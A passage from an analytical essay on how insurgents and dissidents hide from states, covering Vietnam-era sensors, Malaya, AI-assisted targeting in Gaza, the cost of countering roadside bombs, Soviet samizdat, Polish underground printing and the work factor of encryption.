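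In Deitchman's model, Igloo White raised r without letting pilots aim. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate each truck exactly, so crews bombed the whole zone where they knew there were trucks. The North Vietnamese tried to lower r again. They destroyed some sensors, set off others with animals and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse the chemical ones. They also built one or two miles of new road a day, even at the height of the bombing, and some routes had no sensors at all.

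The sensors did better in a small area that the defenders knew well. During the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the sensors tracked the surrounding troops so effectively that even the Marines, who had opposed the barrier, praised them. The Air & Space Forces Association reports that in the North Vietnamese invasion of 1972, tanks came all the way down the trail undetected. An Air Force intelligence officer, however, told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic but could not show that North Vietnam was planning a full invasion instead of its usual infiltration.

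Nalty concludes that the bombing campaigns on the trail did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He attributes this to jungle cover, the resilience of the North Vietnamese, their control over the pace of the war, the limits of the sensors, and poor knowledge of the trail. Concealment was therefore only part of the explanation. North Vietnam was also a state whose allies replaced its trucks, and a rebel group without such allies might not have survived the same losses.

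### How Britain removed the cover in Malaya

The communist guerrillas Britain fought in Malaya from 1948 to 1960 lived in the jungle and relied on Chinese squatters for food and information. Sunderland (1964) explains in *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* that the authorities moved half a million squatters into new settlements and strictly controlled food to keep supplies and intelligence from reaching the jungle. Hunger and military pressure wore down the guerrillas' will to fight.

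The government also learned who the guerrillas were. The Special Branch, the police intelligence service, largely failed to plant agents in the jungle units, whose members distrusted outsiders. It worked out the guerrillas' organisation from captured documents and from fighters who had surrendered or been caught. Komer (1972), in *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect*, describes widely advertised rewards for surrender and the use of former insurgents against their old comrades. Each surrender removed a fighter and could help the police find others.

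In Malaya, the British succeeded without perfect information by separating the guerrillas from the people who might have fed or joined them. This weakens the conclusion that a government with imperfect information can never eradicate insurgents. The government used intelligence together with hunger and resettlement, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from intelligence and how much from the other two.

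This required little technology, but the campaign took twelve years, and the government had to control the daily lives of hundreds of thousands of people. The guerrillas also drew most of their support from one ethnic minority and had little help from abroad. If a movement had support across a whole country, the government would have to move and watch far more people.

### Drones and AI in the search for fighters

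Concealment protects guerrillas only while finding them remains harder than shooting them. Drones can now watch the same ground for hours, and AI software can search the images much faster than human analysts. Together they could show an army where the guerrillas are, which Deitchman assumed it would not know.

Drones have affected concealment most on open ground. Along much of the front in Ukraine, they watch almost continuously, and most civilians have left, so nearly anyone moving there is a soldier. Vehicles and large groups in the open quickly draw fire, and attack drones have shortened the time between finding a target and striking it. Both armies have responded by moving in very small groups and setting out dummy guns and launchers, which waste the enemy's ammunition and attention. Hiding there has become harder and slower, but it still works.

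Cities are much harder to search, because fighters make up a small share of the people in view. In Gaza, an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 Hamas militants lived among 2.1 million people when the war began in October 2023, or at most about 2 percent. Suppose that software marked 90 percent of 40,000 militants as targets, along with 1 percent of civilians. It would mark 36,000 militants and about 20,600 civilians, so more than a third of its targets would be civilians. The same software would mark few civilians on a battlefield that most of them had left.

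Israel's army has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza, although AI's role is disputed. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and was wrong about roughly one in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, estimate how better targeting would change the civilian toll. They divide an army's fire into a share aimed accurately at militants and a remainder that hits people at random. For Gaza, they roughly estimate the accurate share at one third, based on very uncertain casualty figures, and say it may be lower. At one third, killing every militant would also kill about twice as many civilians, or 60,000 to 80,000. Moving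 one percentage point of fire from random to accurate would reduce the civilian toll by about 4.5 percent.

In this model, the ratio of civilian to militant deaths depends on the army's accuracy and the mix of civilians and militants, but not on how much the army fires. AI that identifies targets more accurately would therefore reduce the number of civilians killed per militant, while AI that only produces more targets would let the army kill both faster at the same ratio.

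Kress and MacKay do not include new recruits, who seem to have mattered in Gaza. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost. Kress and Szechtman's model would predict this, but his estimate does not establish why people joined. The new recruits were also probably less skilled than the fighters they replaced.

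Hamas built hundreds of kilometres of tunnels, which better image analysis could not counter because overhead cameras do not record what happens underground. Its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, survived for a year until an Israeli patrol came across him by chance and killed him in October 2024. After two years of searching a territory about 40 kilometres long, Israel had still not recovered twenty living hostages, whom Hamas released under a ceasefire deal in October 2025. Israeli commanders may have known where some of the hostages were but held back for fear of killing them, so the number is an imprecise measure of how well Hamas could hide people.

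Concealment allowed Hamas to survive as an armed organisation, but it did not protect the people its fighters hid among. By the ceasefire, the war had killed tens of thousands of them and damaged or destroyed most of Gaza's buildings.

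## Roadside bombs and the cost of answering them

Guerrillas who shoot at soldiers risk revealing where they are. A roadside bomb removes much of that risk, because the people who planted it can be far away when it explodes. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan made these bombs, which the American military calls improvised explosive devices (IEDs), their main weapon against American troops. The bombs were cheap and the American response was very expensive. Such a gap in cost defeats a defender only under certain conditions, so it does not by itself show that the insurgents were winning an economic contest.

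### When the cost-exchange ratio matters

Suppose that each attack costs the attacker c and that the defender spends d to stop it, so the cost-exchange ratio is d/c. An attacker with a budget of A can make A/c attacks, and stopping them all costs the defender d × A/c. A defender with a budget of D can afford this as long as

d/c ≤ D/A

In other words, the defender can keep going while the cost-exchange ratio is no higher than the ratio of the two budgets.

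If an attack costs $1,000 and stopping it costs $85,000, the defender spends 85 times as much as the attacker. An attacker with $50 million a year can make 50,000 attacks, which cost $4.25 billion to stop. A defender with $10 billion a year can stop them all because its budget is 200 times the attacker's, well above the cost ratio of 85. If the attacker's budget grows to $200 million, the defender's is only 50 times as large. The attacker can then make 200,000 attacks, which would cost $17 billion to stop. The defender runs out of money after stopping about 118,000, and the other 82,000 get through.

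Whether an affordable defence is worth buying depends on how much harm an attack would do. American economists often value saving one life at about $7.5 million. If one attack in fifty would kill a soldier, stopping an attack is worth $150,000 on average in lives alone, so it is worth spending $85,000 to stop one. If only one in two hundred would kill anyone, stopping an attack is worth $37,500, and a defender who cared only about deaths should spend the money elsewhere. The attacker's costs affect this calculation only if low costs encourage more attacks.

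Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, worried about this. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records his speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, when the United States was considering defences against nuclear missiles. Costlow's *A Curious Criterion* (2022) quotes the test he set there, that new defences be "cost effective at the margin". Extra defence had to be cheap enough that the other side would gain nothing by adding missiles to overcome it. Stopping one more attack must therefore cost less than making it (d/c < 1). The defender with the 200-fold budget fails this test badly but can still afford to stop every attack. Nitze's test is stricter because he wanted to avoid an arms race, in which the attacker's budget would not stay fixed.

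Costlow objects that a state should pay more to protect what it values more. He argues that nobody would regret shooting down ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities just because the interceptors cost more than the missiles. He adds that aircraft carriers would fail the test too, since a weapon that could sink a $13 billion ship surely costs far less. These are good reasons not to reject a defense solely because it fails the test, but they don't help a defender who is running out of money. The same dispute has returned over cheap drones and the missiles that armies fire at them.

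### What the bombs cost each side

IEDs caused 48 percent of the 2,189 American military deaths in Iraq between 2006 and 2021 and 45 percent of the 2,016 in Afghanistan, nearly 2,000 deaths in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022). The share is higher when the count includes the wounded. Common Dreams' *How the US Quietly Lost the IED War in Afghanistan* (2012) attributes 59 percent of American casualties from 2009 to 2011 to the bombs (8,680 of 14,627).

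The Pentagon set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006 to lead its response. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Counter-Improvised Explosive Devices* (2012) that JIEDDO had received more than $18 billion between fiscal years 2006 and 2011, and that the Pentagon had spent another $40 billion on vehicles that could withstand the blasts. In 2011 alone, insurgents in Afghanistan used 16,500 bombs against American forces, counting both those that exploded and those that troops found first.

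The bombs became cheaper as the spending grew. Foreign Policy In Focus' *We Could Take a Lesson From Islamist Militants* (2011) repeats a Pentagon estimate that the average cost of the cheapest kinds fell from $1,125 in 2006 to $265 in 2009. GAO documented $4.8 billion of American spending against IEDs in fiscal year 2011. That is about $291,000 for each of the 16,500 bombs, or roughly 1,100 times the 2009 cost of the cheapest kinds.

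That ratio is crude. GAO's total is too low because many projects did not report their spending, but it also includes research and equipment for other places and later years. The $265 leaves out the cost of recruiting, paying and hiding the people who made and planted the bombs. The Royal Australian Air Force warns more generally that the price of a single munition is a poor guide to the cost of using it. Reusable equipment also complicates the comparison. JIEDDO paid $35 million for 300 small bomb-detecting robots, or about $117,000 each, the price of about 440 bombs at $265 each. A robot that helped find that many bombs before it wore out would have cost no more than the bombs.

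Even a ratio of 1,100 to 1 did not threaten American finances. The $4.8 billion was less than 5 percent of the more than $100 billion a year the United States was then spending on the war in Afghanistan. At $265 each, 16,500 bombs would have cost about $4.4 million. The Taliban could certainly have raised more, so the number of bombs probably depended more on materials and on people willing to take the risk than on money.

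### Jamming and searching

Jammers block radio signals, so they protect soldiers only against bombs triggered by radio. The Washington Post's *The Single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (2007) reports that the Pentagon had spent more than $3 billion on 14 types of jammer, some of which also interfered with friendly radios.

Jammers and better armour together seem to have made roadside bombs in Iraq much less effective. War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won* says that insurgents there once needed five attacks to cause one casualty and later needed twenty. LAist reports 33,900 IED attacks on American troops in Iraq in 2007. That many attacks would cause about 6,800 casualties at the earlier rate and about 1,700 at the later one.

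The record looks worse in Afghanistan. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018), in *Insurgent Learning*, used declassified records of individual explosions there from 2006 to 2014 and found that neither the detonation rate nor the casualty rate declined. They think the insurgents adapted quickly enough to cancel out the American investments. The bombs might have become deadlier without those investments, so the money was not necessarily wasted, but the findings suggest that the United States was spending billions of dollars a year only to keep these rates from rising.

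Sources disagree about how often troops found bombs before they exploded. War on the Rocks reports that the share of bombs troops found and cleared rose from 40 percent early in the two wars to 60 percent by the end of 2011. The Center for Public Integrity's *Counter-IED efforts still beset by poor oversight and duplication* (2012) says that a soldier's chance of finding a bomb first had stayed at about 50 percent since the Pentagon created JIEDDO in 2006. Some of the improvement may have come before then, but the two accounts still differ about 2011, and both imply that at least 40 percent of bombs went off.

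### Armoured vehicles

The most expensive response was the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, which sits high off the ground and has a V-shaped hull to deflect blasts. American forces were already using a few to clear routes in 2003. Lamb (2017) recounts in *Tell-Tale MRAPS* that Marines in Iraq urgently requested more in February 2005, but the Pentagon started no large programme for over two years. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, learned about the vehicles by chance from a newspaper. In March 2007 he made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, although no senior official supported his crash programme. More than 10,000 reached the troops within eighteen months. Deciding to buy the vehicles therefore took up most of the adaptation time.

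The Pentagon claimed that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, the army's standard light vehicle (Breaking Defense, 2012). The Congressional Research Service gives the Pentagon's casualty rates as 6 percent for MRAPs and 22 percent for armoured Humvees, less than a fourfold difference. Those rates include the wounded, while the Pentagon's 14-times figure probably counts only deaths.

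Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, asked whether heavier vehicles saved enough lives to justify their price. Their sample covered about a fifth of the army's battalions in one theatre of war over 71 months. They compared the number of deaths in each unit as new vehicles arrived, allowing for differences between months, provinces and units. Security rules stopped them from naming the vehicles, but their later essay in *Foreign Affairs* made clear that the heavy vehicles were MRAPs and the medium ones were armoured Humvees.

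| Vehicle | Purchase price | Cost of three years' deployment | Estimated effect on infantry deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $50,000 | $143,000 | Starting point |
| Medium | $170,000 | $345,000 | Fewer deaths than with light vehicles, at $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved |
| Heavy | $600,000 | $780,000 | Little or no further reduction |

Replacing light vehicles with medium ones was probably cost-effective for infantry units. Rohlfs and Sullivan set the threshold at $7.5 million per life saved, and the three estimates they trusted most were $1.1 million, $1.8 million and $9.1 million. The switch did not reduce deaths in administrative units, which encountered few bombs.

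A heavy vehicle cost $435,000 more to deploy than a medium one, so every 17 heavy vehicles had to prevent one death over three years to meet the same threshold. Rohlfs and Sullivan ran the infantry analysis in seven ways, and the MRAP missed the threshold in all of them. Four versions gave costs between $15.8 million and $424 million per life saved, and the other three showed a slight increase in deaths. Estimates that vary this much are imprecise.

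Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist with the Marine Corps who had accused officials of delaying MRAPs, argued that researchers should instead examine casualties attack by attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan answered him in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013). They accepted that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP, but argued that insurgents may respond by attacking soldiers on foot, and that soldiers who feel safer may take more risks. They also found that armoured units which received MRAPs used their tanks less. Counting a unit's total deaths captures these effects, which counting deaths per attack misses.

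Lamb's main objection is that Rohlfs and Sullivan judge the vehicles by deaths and ignore the wounded. They did estimate injuries separately, but left them out of their cost per life saved. The omission matters because most casualties survive, often with injuries that need expensive care for years, and because replacing the experienced soldiers in a full vehicle can cost more than an MRAP.

Rohlfs and Sullivan supplied what may be the best argument for the MRAP. Most of the heavy vehicles arrived in a quiet period, and the average medium vehicle's unit took casualties more than four times as often as the average heavy vehicle's unit. When they adjusted for this with a back-of-the-envelope calculation, the cost fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved, well within their threshold. This adjustment would reconcile the two sides' evidence. The vehicles protected the people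 inside them, but most arrived when there were few attacks left to protect against. This supports buying MRAPs earlier, in 2005, more than it supports never buying them.

### Action against the networks

As early as 2003, some American officers wanted to break up the groups that made and planted the bombs instead of waiting for explosions. The Washington Post found that in 2007 most of the effort still went into surviving the blast.

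IEDs killed 92 American troops in Iraq in May 2007 and 11 in May 2008. Microwave Journal's *Road Hazards* (2008) reports that Pentagon officials attributed the decline to about 7,000 new MRAPs, along with better intelligence, better training and more help from Iraqis. The vehicles cannot have started the decline, because casualties began to fall before many of them had arrived. War on the Rocks dates a steep drop in the number of attacks to June 2007. By then the United States had sent more troops, and Sunni groups that had fought the Americans were turning against al-Qaeda in Iraq, a movement known as the Awakening.

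Events in Afghanistan suggest that this local help mattered more than the equipment. According to CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010), bombs wounded about 336 American soldiers a month in Iraq between 2004 and 2008, but only about 34 a month in the first nine months of 2009, when most of the combat troops were still there. In Afghanistan, bombs wounded 18 soldiers in September 2008, 179 in September 2009 and 388 in September 2010. American forces had much the same technology in both countries. Part of the increase in Afghanistan came from sending more troops, which gave the Taliban more targets, but the number of troops did not grow twentyfold as the number of wounded did.

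Killing the leaders of bomb-making groups may even have made things worse. Ross's *U.S. Held “Losing The Battle” Against IEDs In Afghanistan* relays journalist Andrew Cockburn's account of research by the analyst Rex Rivolo, which found that attacks within three miles rose by an average of 20 percent after such a killing. A replacement usually took over within a day and, Rivolo thought, worked harder than his predecessor. This evidence is second-hand, and American forces may have struck most often where violence was already rising. Still, it fits the contrast between the two countries, since a network can replace a leader quickly but has more trouble operating among people who report it to the enemy.

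### What nobody measured

GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) found that after four years and $17 billion in funding, JIEDDO still had no reliable way to measure its overall effectiveness. JIEDDO tracked its own activity, such as how fast it answered urgent requests from the field, but not whether that activity reduced the threat from the bombs. Officials replied that they could not establish a statistical link between their projects and the trend in attacks. Soldiers in combat also had more urgent tasks than collecting data. In Iraq, the effects of the new vehicles, the extra troops and the Awakening were hard to separate because all three came within about a year.

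GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012) reported that JIEDDO had adopted a set of performance measures and then dropped them as irrelevant to its goals. Later that year GAO counted 1,340 possible counter-IED projects across 45 organisations. Nineteen of those organisations were running 107 projects against a single type of bomb, and JIEDDO did not return GAO's survey for 81 percent of its own projects. In 2016 Tilghman reported in *Military Times* that the Pentagon's inspector general had found eight more projects, worth $112.5 million, that the agency had continued or ended without a proper assessment.

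The $291,000 figure is American spending for each bomb that insurgents used. Nobody knows how many of those bombs the spending stopped, so nobody can calculate the true cost-exchange ratio.

### Did the bombs decide either war?

The bombs limited American power by leading the United States to spend at least $58 billion on JIEDDO and MRAPs and by restricting where its soldiers could go. Rohlfs and Sullivan heard of soldiers who avoided certain dirt roads and bridges because their MRAPs were too heavy. The MRAPs probably also worsened the problem Lyall and Wilson describe, that soldiers in vehicles learn little about the people around them.

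Unlike the Stinger, the IED did not depend on one patron. The American military accused Iran of supplying some of the deadliest bombs in Iraq, but insurgents there and in Afghanistan could make most of theirs without foreign help. IEDs were also used widely elsewhere. Brookings' *The Evolution of Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs)* reports an average of 608 attacks a month in 99 other countries during the first nine months of 2011, after the number outside Iraq and Afghanistan had doubled in three years. A ratio of military costs does not include the harm these attacks did to civilians.

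Roadside bombs did not force American troops to leave Iraq. Deaths from the bombs had fallen steeply years before the last troops left in December 2011, on a timetable that the American and Iraqi governments had agreed on in 2008. The Iraqi government survived the withdrawal.

The case that roadside bombs decided the war is stronger in Afghanistan, where the Taliban won. But the bombs caused the most casualties between 2009 and 2012, and American troops stayed until August 2021. Mack's argument about wars that a powerful country can survive losing offers a more plausible link between the bombs and the American withdrawal. The bombs caused almost half of American deaths over those years, which must have contributed to the public's weariness with the war, although nobody has separated their effect from that of the war's length. The United States could still afford to keep fighting when it left,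 so the deaths probably mattered more than the financial cost.

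## Samizdat and the copying of forbidden texts

Governments in the Soviet bloc owned the printing presses and broadcasting stations and censored their output. In Poland, even obituaries and advertisements needed the censors' approval, and the state controlled the sale of paper, as Doucette explains in *Books Are Weapons* (2017), a history of the Polish underground press. Dissidents could not match this equipment, so they copied banned texts at home and passed them from hand to hand, a practice Russians called samizdat, or "self-publishing". It required only a typewriter, carbon paper and time, but a typist could go to prison for it.

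### How retyping adds up

Carbon paper lets a typist make several copies at once. The dissident singer Alexander Galich put the number at four for an East German Erika typewriter, while Alexander Podrabinek, who had long experience of samizdat, said people regularly made six. Both figures come from A Chronicle of Current Events' *About* (2026), the introduction to a website of translated samizdat.

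If each typing of a text yields k copies, each copy has one reader, and a share p of readers retype the text, then each typing leads to kp more typings on average. If k is 5 and one reader in five retypes, kp is 1, and each round of typing adds five copies on average. If arrests cut the retyping rate to one in ten, the rounds add an average of 5 copies, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the average total never passes 10.

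| Readers who retype | New typings per typing | Copies after 5 rounds | Copies after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in five | 2 | 155 | 5,115 |
| One in five | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| One in ten | 0.5 | about 10 | about 10 |

The police can therefore greatly reduce copying without catching every typist. If they frighten half of the typists into stopping, the share of readers who retype a text falls from two in five to one in five, and the ten-round total falls by 99 percent. Readers can offset this by sharing copies. If ten people read each copy, only one in fifty has to retype it to keep the chain going. Real chains grow more slowly than in the table, because people in the same circle soon offer each other texts they have already read.

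### Finding the typists

Samizdat works only while copying a text is easier than finding the people who copy it, so governments tried to make copying harder and copyists easier to find. Soviet institutions kept photocopiers in locked rooms. In Romania, a decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Owners had to bring in their machines twice a year so that the police could compare the imprints with clandestine leaflets, according to the Sighet Memorial, a Romanian museum. Worn or crooked letters can identify a typewriter, so the register made it much easier to trace a text to a typist. When a text had been retyped many times, though, a seized copy identified only the last person to type it.

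Soviet law punished "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda", but the KGB, the Soviet security service, relied much more on intimidation than on trials. *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, the Hoover Institution's summary of a 2004 conference, reports KGB figures given there by Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general. Between 1965 and 1971 the KGB arrested 414 people for anti-Soviet activity, broke up 1,574 illegal groups and issued 44,730 official warnings, or about 108 warnings for each arrest. A warning took far less work than a trial and could still persuade someone to stop typing. The figures cover every kind of anti-Soviet activity, so they do not show how many people were arrested or warned for copying texts.

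### Tapes, foreign presses and radio

Dissidents also found ways to spread texts without retyping them. People copied banned songs from one tape recorder to another, a practice known as magnitizdat. Sympathisers abroad printed manuscripts that travellers had carried out, and some of the printed copies were carried back into the Soviet Union. The foreign presses were out of reach of the Soviet police, who could still search luggage at the border. Corti (2018) describes several of these publishers, including the Alexander Herzen Foundation, which the Dutch scholar Karel van het Reve helped set up in Amsterdam in 1969.

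Radio also avoided the border search. Radio Liberty, which the American government funded, read samizdat aloud in Russian and other Soviet languages. Parta estimates in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* that Western stations together reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week during the 1980s. Radio Liberty alone reached about 7 percent in 1980 and 10 percent in 1985. These estimates come from interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad, who were not typical of the population, but surveys inside Russia in the early 1990s gave compatible results. Soviet citizens could listen legally, but passing on what they heard could be a crime.

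The Soviet government responded by jamming broadcasts, or transmitting noise on the same frequency. It eventually built about 3,000 jamming transmitters against roughly 150 Western transmitters. But in their *Memorandum to Central Committee* (1986), the Politburo members Yegor Ligachev and Viktor Chebrikov admitted that local jamming worked only within about 30 kilometres of 81 cities, and that covering the whole country well would be difficult and expensive. They proposed to stop jamming the BBC and the Voice of America and use the freed transmitters against Radio Liberty and a few other stations.

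Jamming almost certainly cost more than broadcasting, but nobody outside the Soviet government knew how much more. NZPA's *Russian jamming fails to block radio* gives a 1980 BBC estimate of $425,000 a day, or about $155 million a year. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* cited British experts who put the cost at $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts. The two estimates differ almost eightfold, and the BBC had an interest in making jamming look wasteful.

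The spending on jamming was only partly effective. About half of the listeners in a survey from the early 1980s said they tuned in less often after the Soviet Union resumed jamming most stations in August 1980. When jamming of Radio Liberty ended in November 1988, its weekly audience rose from 10 to 16.8 percent of adults, though Parta found that most of its new listeners had come from other Western stations. Despite unfavourable cost-exchange ratios, the Soviet Union jammed broadcasts for forty years and the United States spent billions on countering roadside bombs. The broadcasters depended on foreign governments, as the mujahideen did for their Stinger missiles, but several governments paid for stations, so no single one could silence them all.

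### The Chronicle of Current Events

The *Chronicle of Current Events* was the main periodical of the Soviet human rights movement. It reported on searches, arrests, trials and conditions in prisons, labour camps and psychiatric hospitals. The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya compiled the first issue in April 1968 and typed six copies, which she gave to friends to retype. Hundreds of copies circulated. If everyone who received a copy had made six more, three rounds of typing would have produced 258.

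Readers passed news to the editors back along the chain that distributed the *Chronicle*. A reader who knew of an arrest told the person who had supplied his copy, who told his own supplier, and so on back to Moscow. The translator John Crowfoot told Journalism Is Not a Crime that the editors warned readers never to trace the chain themselves. An informer who obtained an issue would therefore usually know only the person who had handed it over.

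Crowfoot adds that some of the editors were scientists and wanted their reports to be accurate and unemotional. Accuracy also had a legal purpose, because one of the laws against samizdat applied only to statements the writer knew to be false. Accuracy did not help in court, however. The *Chronicle* reported on 424 political trials in fifteen years, and none ended in acquittal.

The KGB arrested Gorbanevskaya in December 1969 while she was preparing the eleventh issue. Others finished it on time and included a report of her arrest. Since arresting one editor had not worked, the KGB later threatened the whole group. In 1972 it arrested two prominent activists, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, and pressed them into urging their friends to stop. The two men also passed on a warning that each new issue would lead to an arrest, possibly of someone who had not worked on it. After the issue dated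 October 1972, the editors released nothing for about a year and a half.

On 7 May 1974 three of them, Tatyana Velikanova, Sergei Kovalev and Tatyana Khodorovich, handed three delayed issues to foreign correspondents. They took responsibility under their own names for distributing the *Chronicle*, hoping this would make it harder to blame anyone else. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Samizdat Review* (1974), a programme about the new issues, is dated eight days later. American and Canadian diplomats helped carry typescripts out of the country, and a press in New York printed them in Russian. The KGB arrested Kovalev that December, and he received seven years in labour camps followed by three in exile. Khodorovich had to emigrate, and Velikanova went to a camp after her arrest in 1979.

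Repression also slowed the *Chronicle*. The issue dated 20 May 1972 began to circulate about a month later, according to Amnesty International's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1972), but the one dated December 1981 did not appear in Moscow until March 1983. As the *Chronicle*'s network of informants grew, its issues became longer and harder to copy. They went from 51 pages in early 1972 to 182 in 1978 and 230 in the issue dated December 1981. At six pages an hour, a typist would need about eight and a half hours to copy the shortest of these and 38 hours to copy the longest.

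In February 1981 the KGB seized an issue of the *Chronicle of Current Events* that was almost ready. The *Chronicle* ended in November 1983, when the KGB arrested its last editor, Yuri Shikhanovich.

### How far samizdat reached

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, assessed samizdat for the party leadership in December 1970. In the translation, *KGB report about samizdat, 15 January 1971* (2014), he counted more than 400 political, economic and philosophical texts since 1965 and said the movement was trying to create the semblance of an opposition. His officers had identified about 300 people who produced such material, in a country of more than 240 million. The shift in their writing from banned fiction to political programmes worried Andropov more than their number did.

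Nobody counted samizdat's readers, but if each of 500 copies of an issue had twenty readers, the issue would have reached 10,000 people. Radio Liberty was reaching about 20 million adults a week by 1985, so most people who knew anything of samizdat probably heard it on the radio. Even that audience may not have cared much about politics. Soviet sociologists found in the 1970s that 69 percent of listeners to foreign radio tuned in for music and 38 percent for news about their own country. Kalugin thought that Radio Liberty's political programmes had little influence on ordinary listeners and mainly influenced senior party members, who read the KGB's transcripts for years and came to see that the country needed to change.

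The *Chronicle* probably mattered most to the activists themselves. Kornadut (2025) credits it with bringing together everything the human rights movement was doing. According to *The "Chronicle" in Russian* (A Chronicle of Current Events), Ludmilla Alexeyeva, a dissident who wrote a history of the movement, considered the *Chronicle* the first link between groups in distant parts of the country, and between human rights activists and other dissidents. A few hundred copies could connect these groups even if most Soviet citizens never saw one.

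By the time Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the *Chronicle* had not appeared for over a year and many of its editors were in camps, in exile or abroad, which supports the view that repression had largely contained the movement before the reforms began. Copying continued, however. By Kalugin's figures, the number of anonymous authors distributing anti-Soviet literature rose from 1,660 in 1978 to 20,000 in 1981. The number of documents the KGB confiscated only doubled, so part of that rise may reflect a change in counting. Catholic priests and nuns in Lithuania kept a similar periodical going until 1989. Samizdat made Soviet censorship less effective, but there is little evidence that it forced Gorbachev to relax the controls.

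### Underground printing in Poland

Polish dissidents first followed the Soviet method of retyping texts. After workers' protests in 1976 led to the founding of the opposition Workers' Defence Committee, some members wanted to keep retyping because it involved readers and seemed less likely to provoke a crackdown. Younger activists wanted machines, and they prevailed, as Bertram recounts in *A Community in print*. Dissidents from Lublin had smuggled in a small duplicator that spring, and others bought four more at a sale at the American embassy in Warsaw. In autumn 1977 NOWA, the leading underground publisher, secretly printed 3,000 copies of a novel at a state printing house. Typists making six copies at a time would have had to type the whole book 500 times.

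By 1989 Polish publishers had issued more than 6,500 books and at least 5,500 periodicals without the censors' approval. Bertram gives about 900 books and 80 periodicals for Czechoslovakia, over 300 periodicals for the Soviet Union, and only a few dozen publications each for Hungary and East Germany. Doucette estimates that the Polish readership grew from thousands in the 1970s to millions in the 1980s. Sales helped finance the opposition. She also argues that printing made dissidents organise, because they had to meet regularly, raise money, hide equipment and arrange deliveries.

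A duplicator is easier to find than a typist, and the Polish police raided the underground thousands of times during the 1980s. Their agents even ran some of the publishing houses. But the Polish authorities punished dissidents less harshly than Soviet ones did, partly because in the 1970s they feared losing Western loans. To stop the printers, the government therefore had to risk political consequences as well as find them. A government that did not need foreign credit might have cracked down harder.

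The CIA also supported the underground, spending about $20 million between 1983 and 1990 by Kozłowski's account. Its helpers smuggled in photocopiers, ink and money, according to Law & Liberty. This aid expanded a movement that had already been printing for seven years, though its first machines had also come from abroad. Emigrants, paying readers and state print shops contributed too, so no single supplier could have shut the movement down.

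Doucette calls the underground press the secret of the Polish opposition's success. In the June 1989 elections, Solidarity candidates won 99 of the 100 Senate seats and every lower-house seat they were allowed to contest. She rejects the historian Stephen Kotkin's argument that communist governments fell because of unpayable debts, political bankruptcy and the loss of Gorbachev's support. Kotkin's explanation fits the region better, since the governments of Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia gave up power within months of Poland's, even though the underground presses in those countries were far smaller. Doucette's evidence is stronger on Poland itself, where the opposition had a national organisation, known leaders and an experienced press when the government agreed to negotiate.

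## Encryption and the cost of breaking it

Police who seized a samizdat text could read it at once. Encryption prevents this by scrambling a message so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can read it. Using it no longer takes skill or money, because popular messaging apps encrypt by default. Governments have rarely broken good encryption by calculation, so they have mostly looked for ways around it. In 2026, however, AI systems began to find weaknesses in the underlying mathematics.

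### The work factor

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. An attacker without the key can use a brute-force attack, trying every possible key until one produces readable text. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work. The computation needed to break a message without the key is called the work factor.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Suppose an attacker tests a trillion trillion (10²⁴) keys a second, roughly a thousand times the combined hash rate of the world's Bitcoin miners in 2025. Trying every key would take 3.4 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 10.8 million years. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through, after about 5.4 million years.

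| Key length | Typical use | Time to try every key at 10²⁴ a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | American software for export, early 1990s | A trillionth of a second |
| 56 bits | American government standard from 1977 | 72 billionths of a second |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip, 1993 | 1.2 seconds |
| 128 bits | Web browsing and messaging today | 10.8 million years |
| 256 bits | American national security systems today | 3.7 × 10⁴⁵ years |

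Longer keys require little extra computation from the user. The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), scrambles each block of data in ten rounds with a 128-bit key and in fourteen with a 256-bit key. About 40 percent more computation by the user therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹²⁸. Adding just ten bits to a key offsets a thousandfold increase in the number of computers the attacker has.

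Armies defending against roadside bombs spent far more than their attackers. With encryption, the weaker party is the defender, and the cost-exchange ratio is close to zero. As long as trying keys is the best available attack, the attacker's larger budget hardly matters. But a flaw in the cipher can reduce the work required by many bits at once, and a thief who steals the key doesn't need to break the cipher.

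### Encryption between strangers

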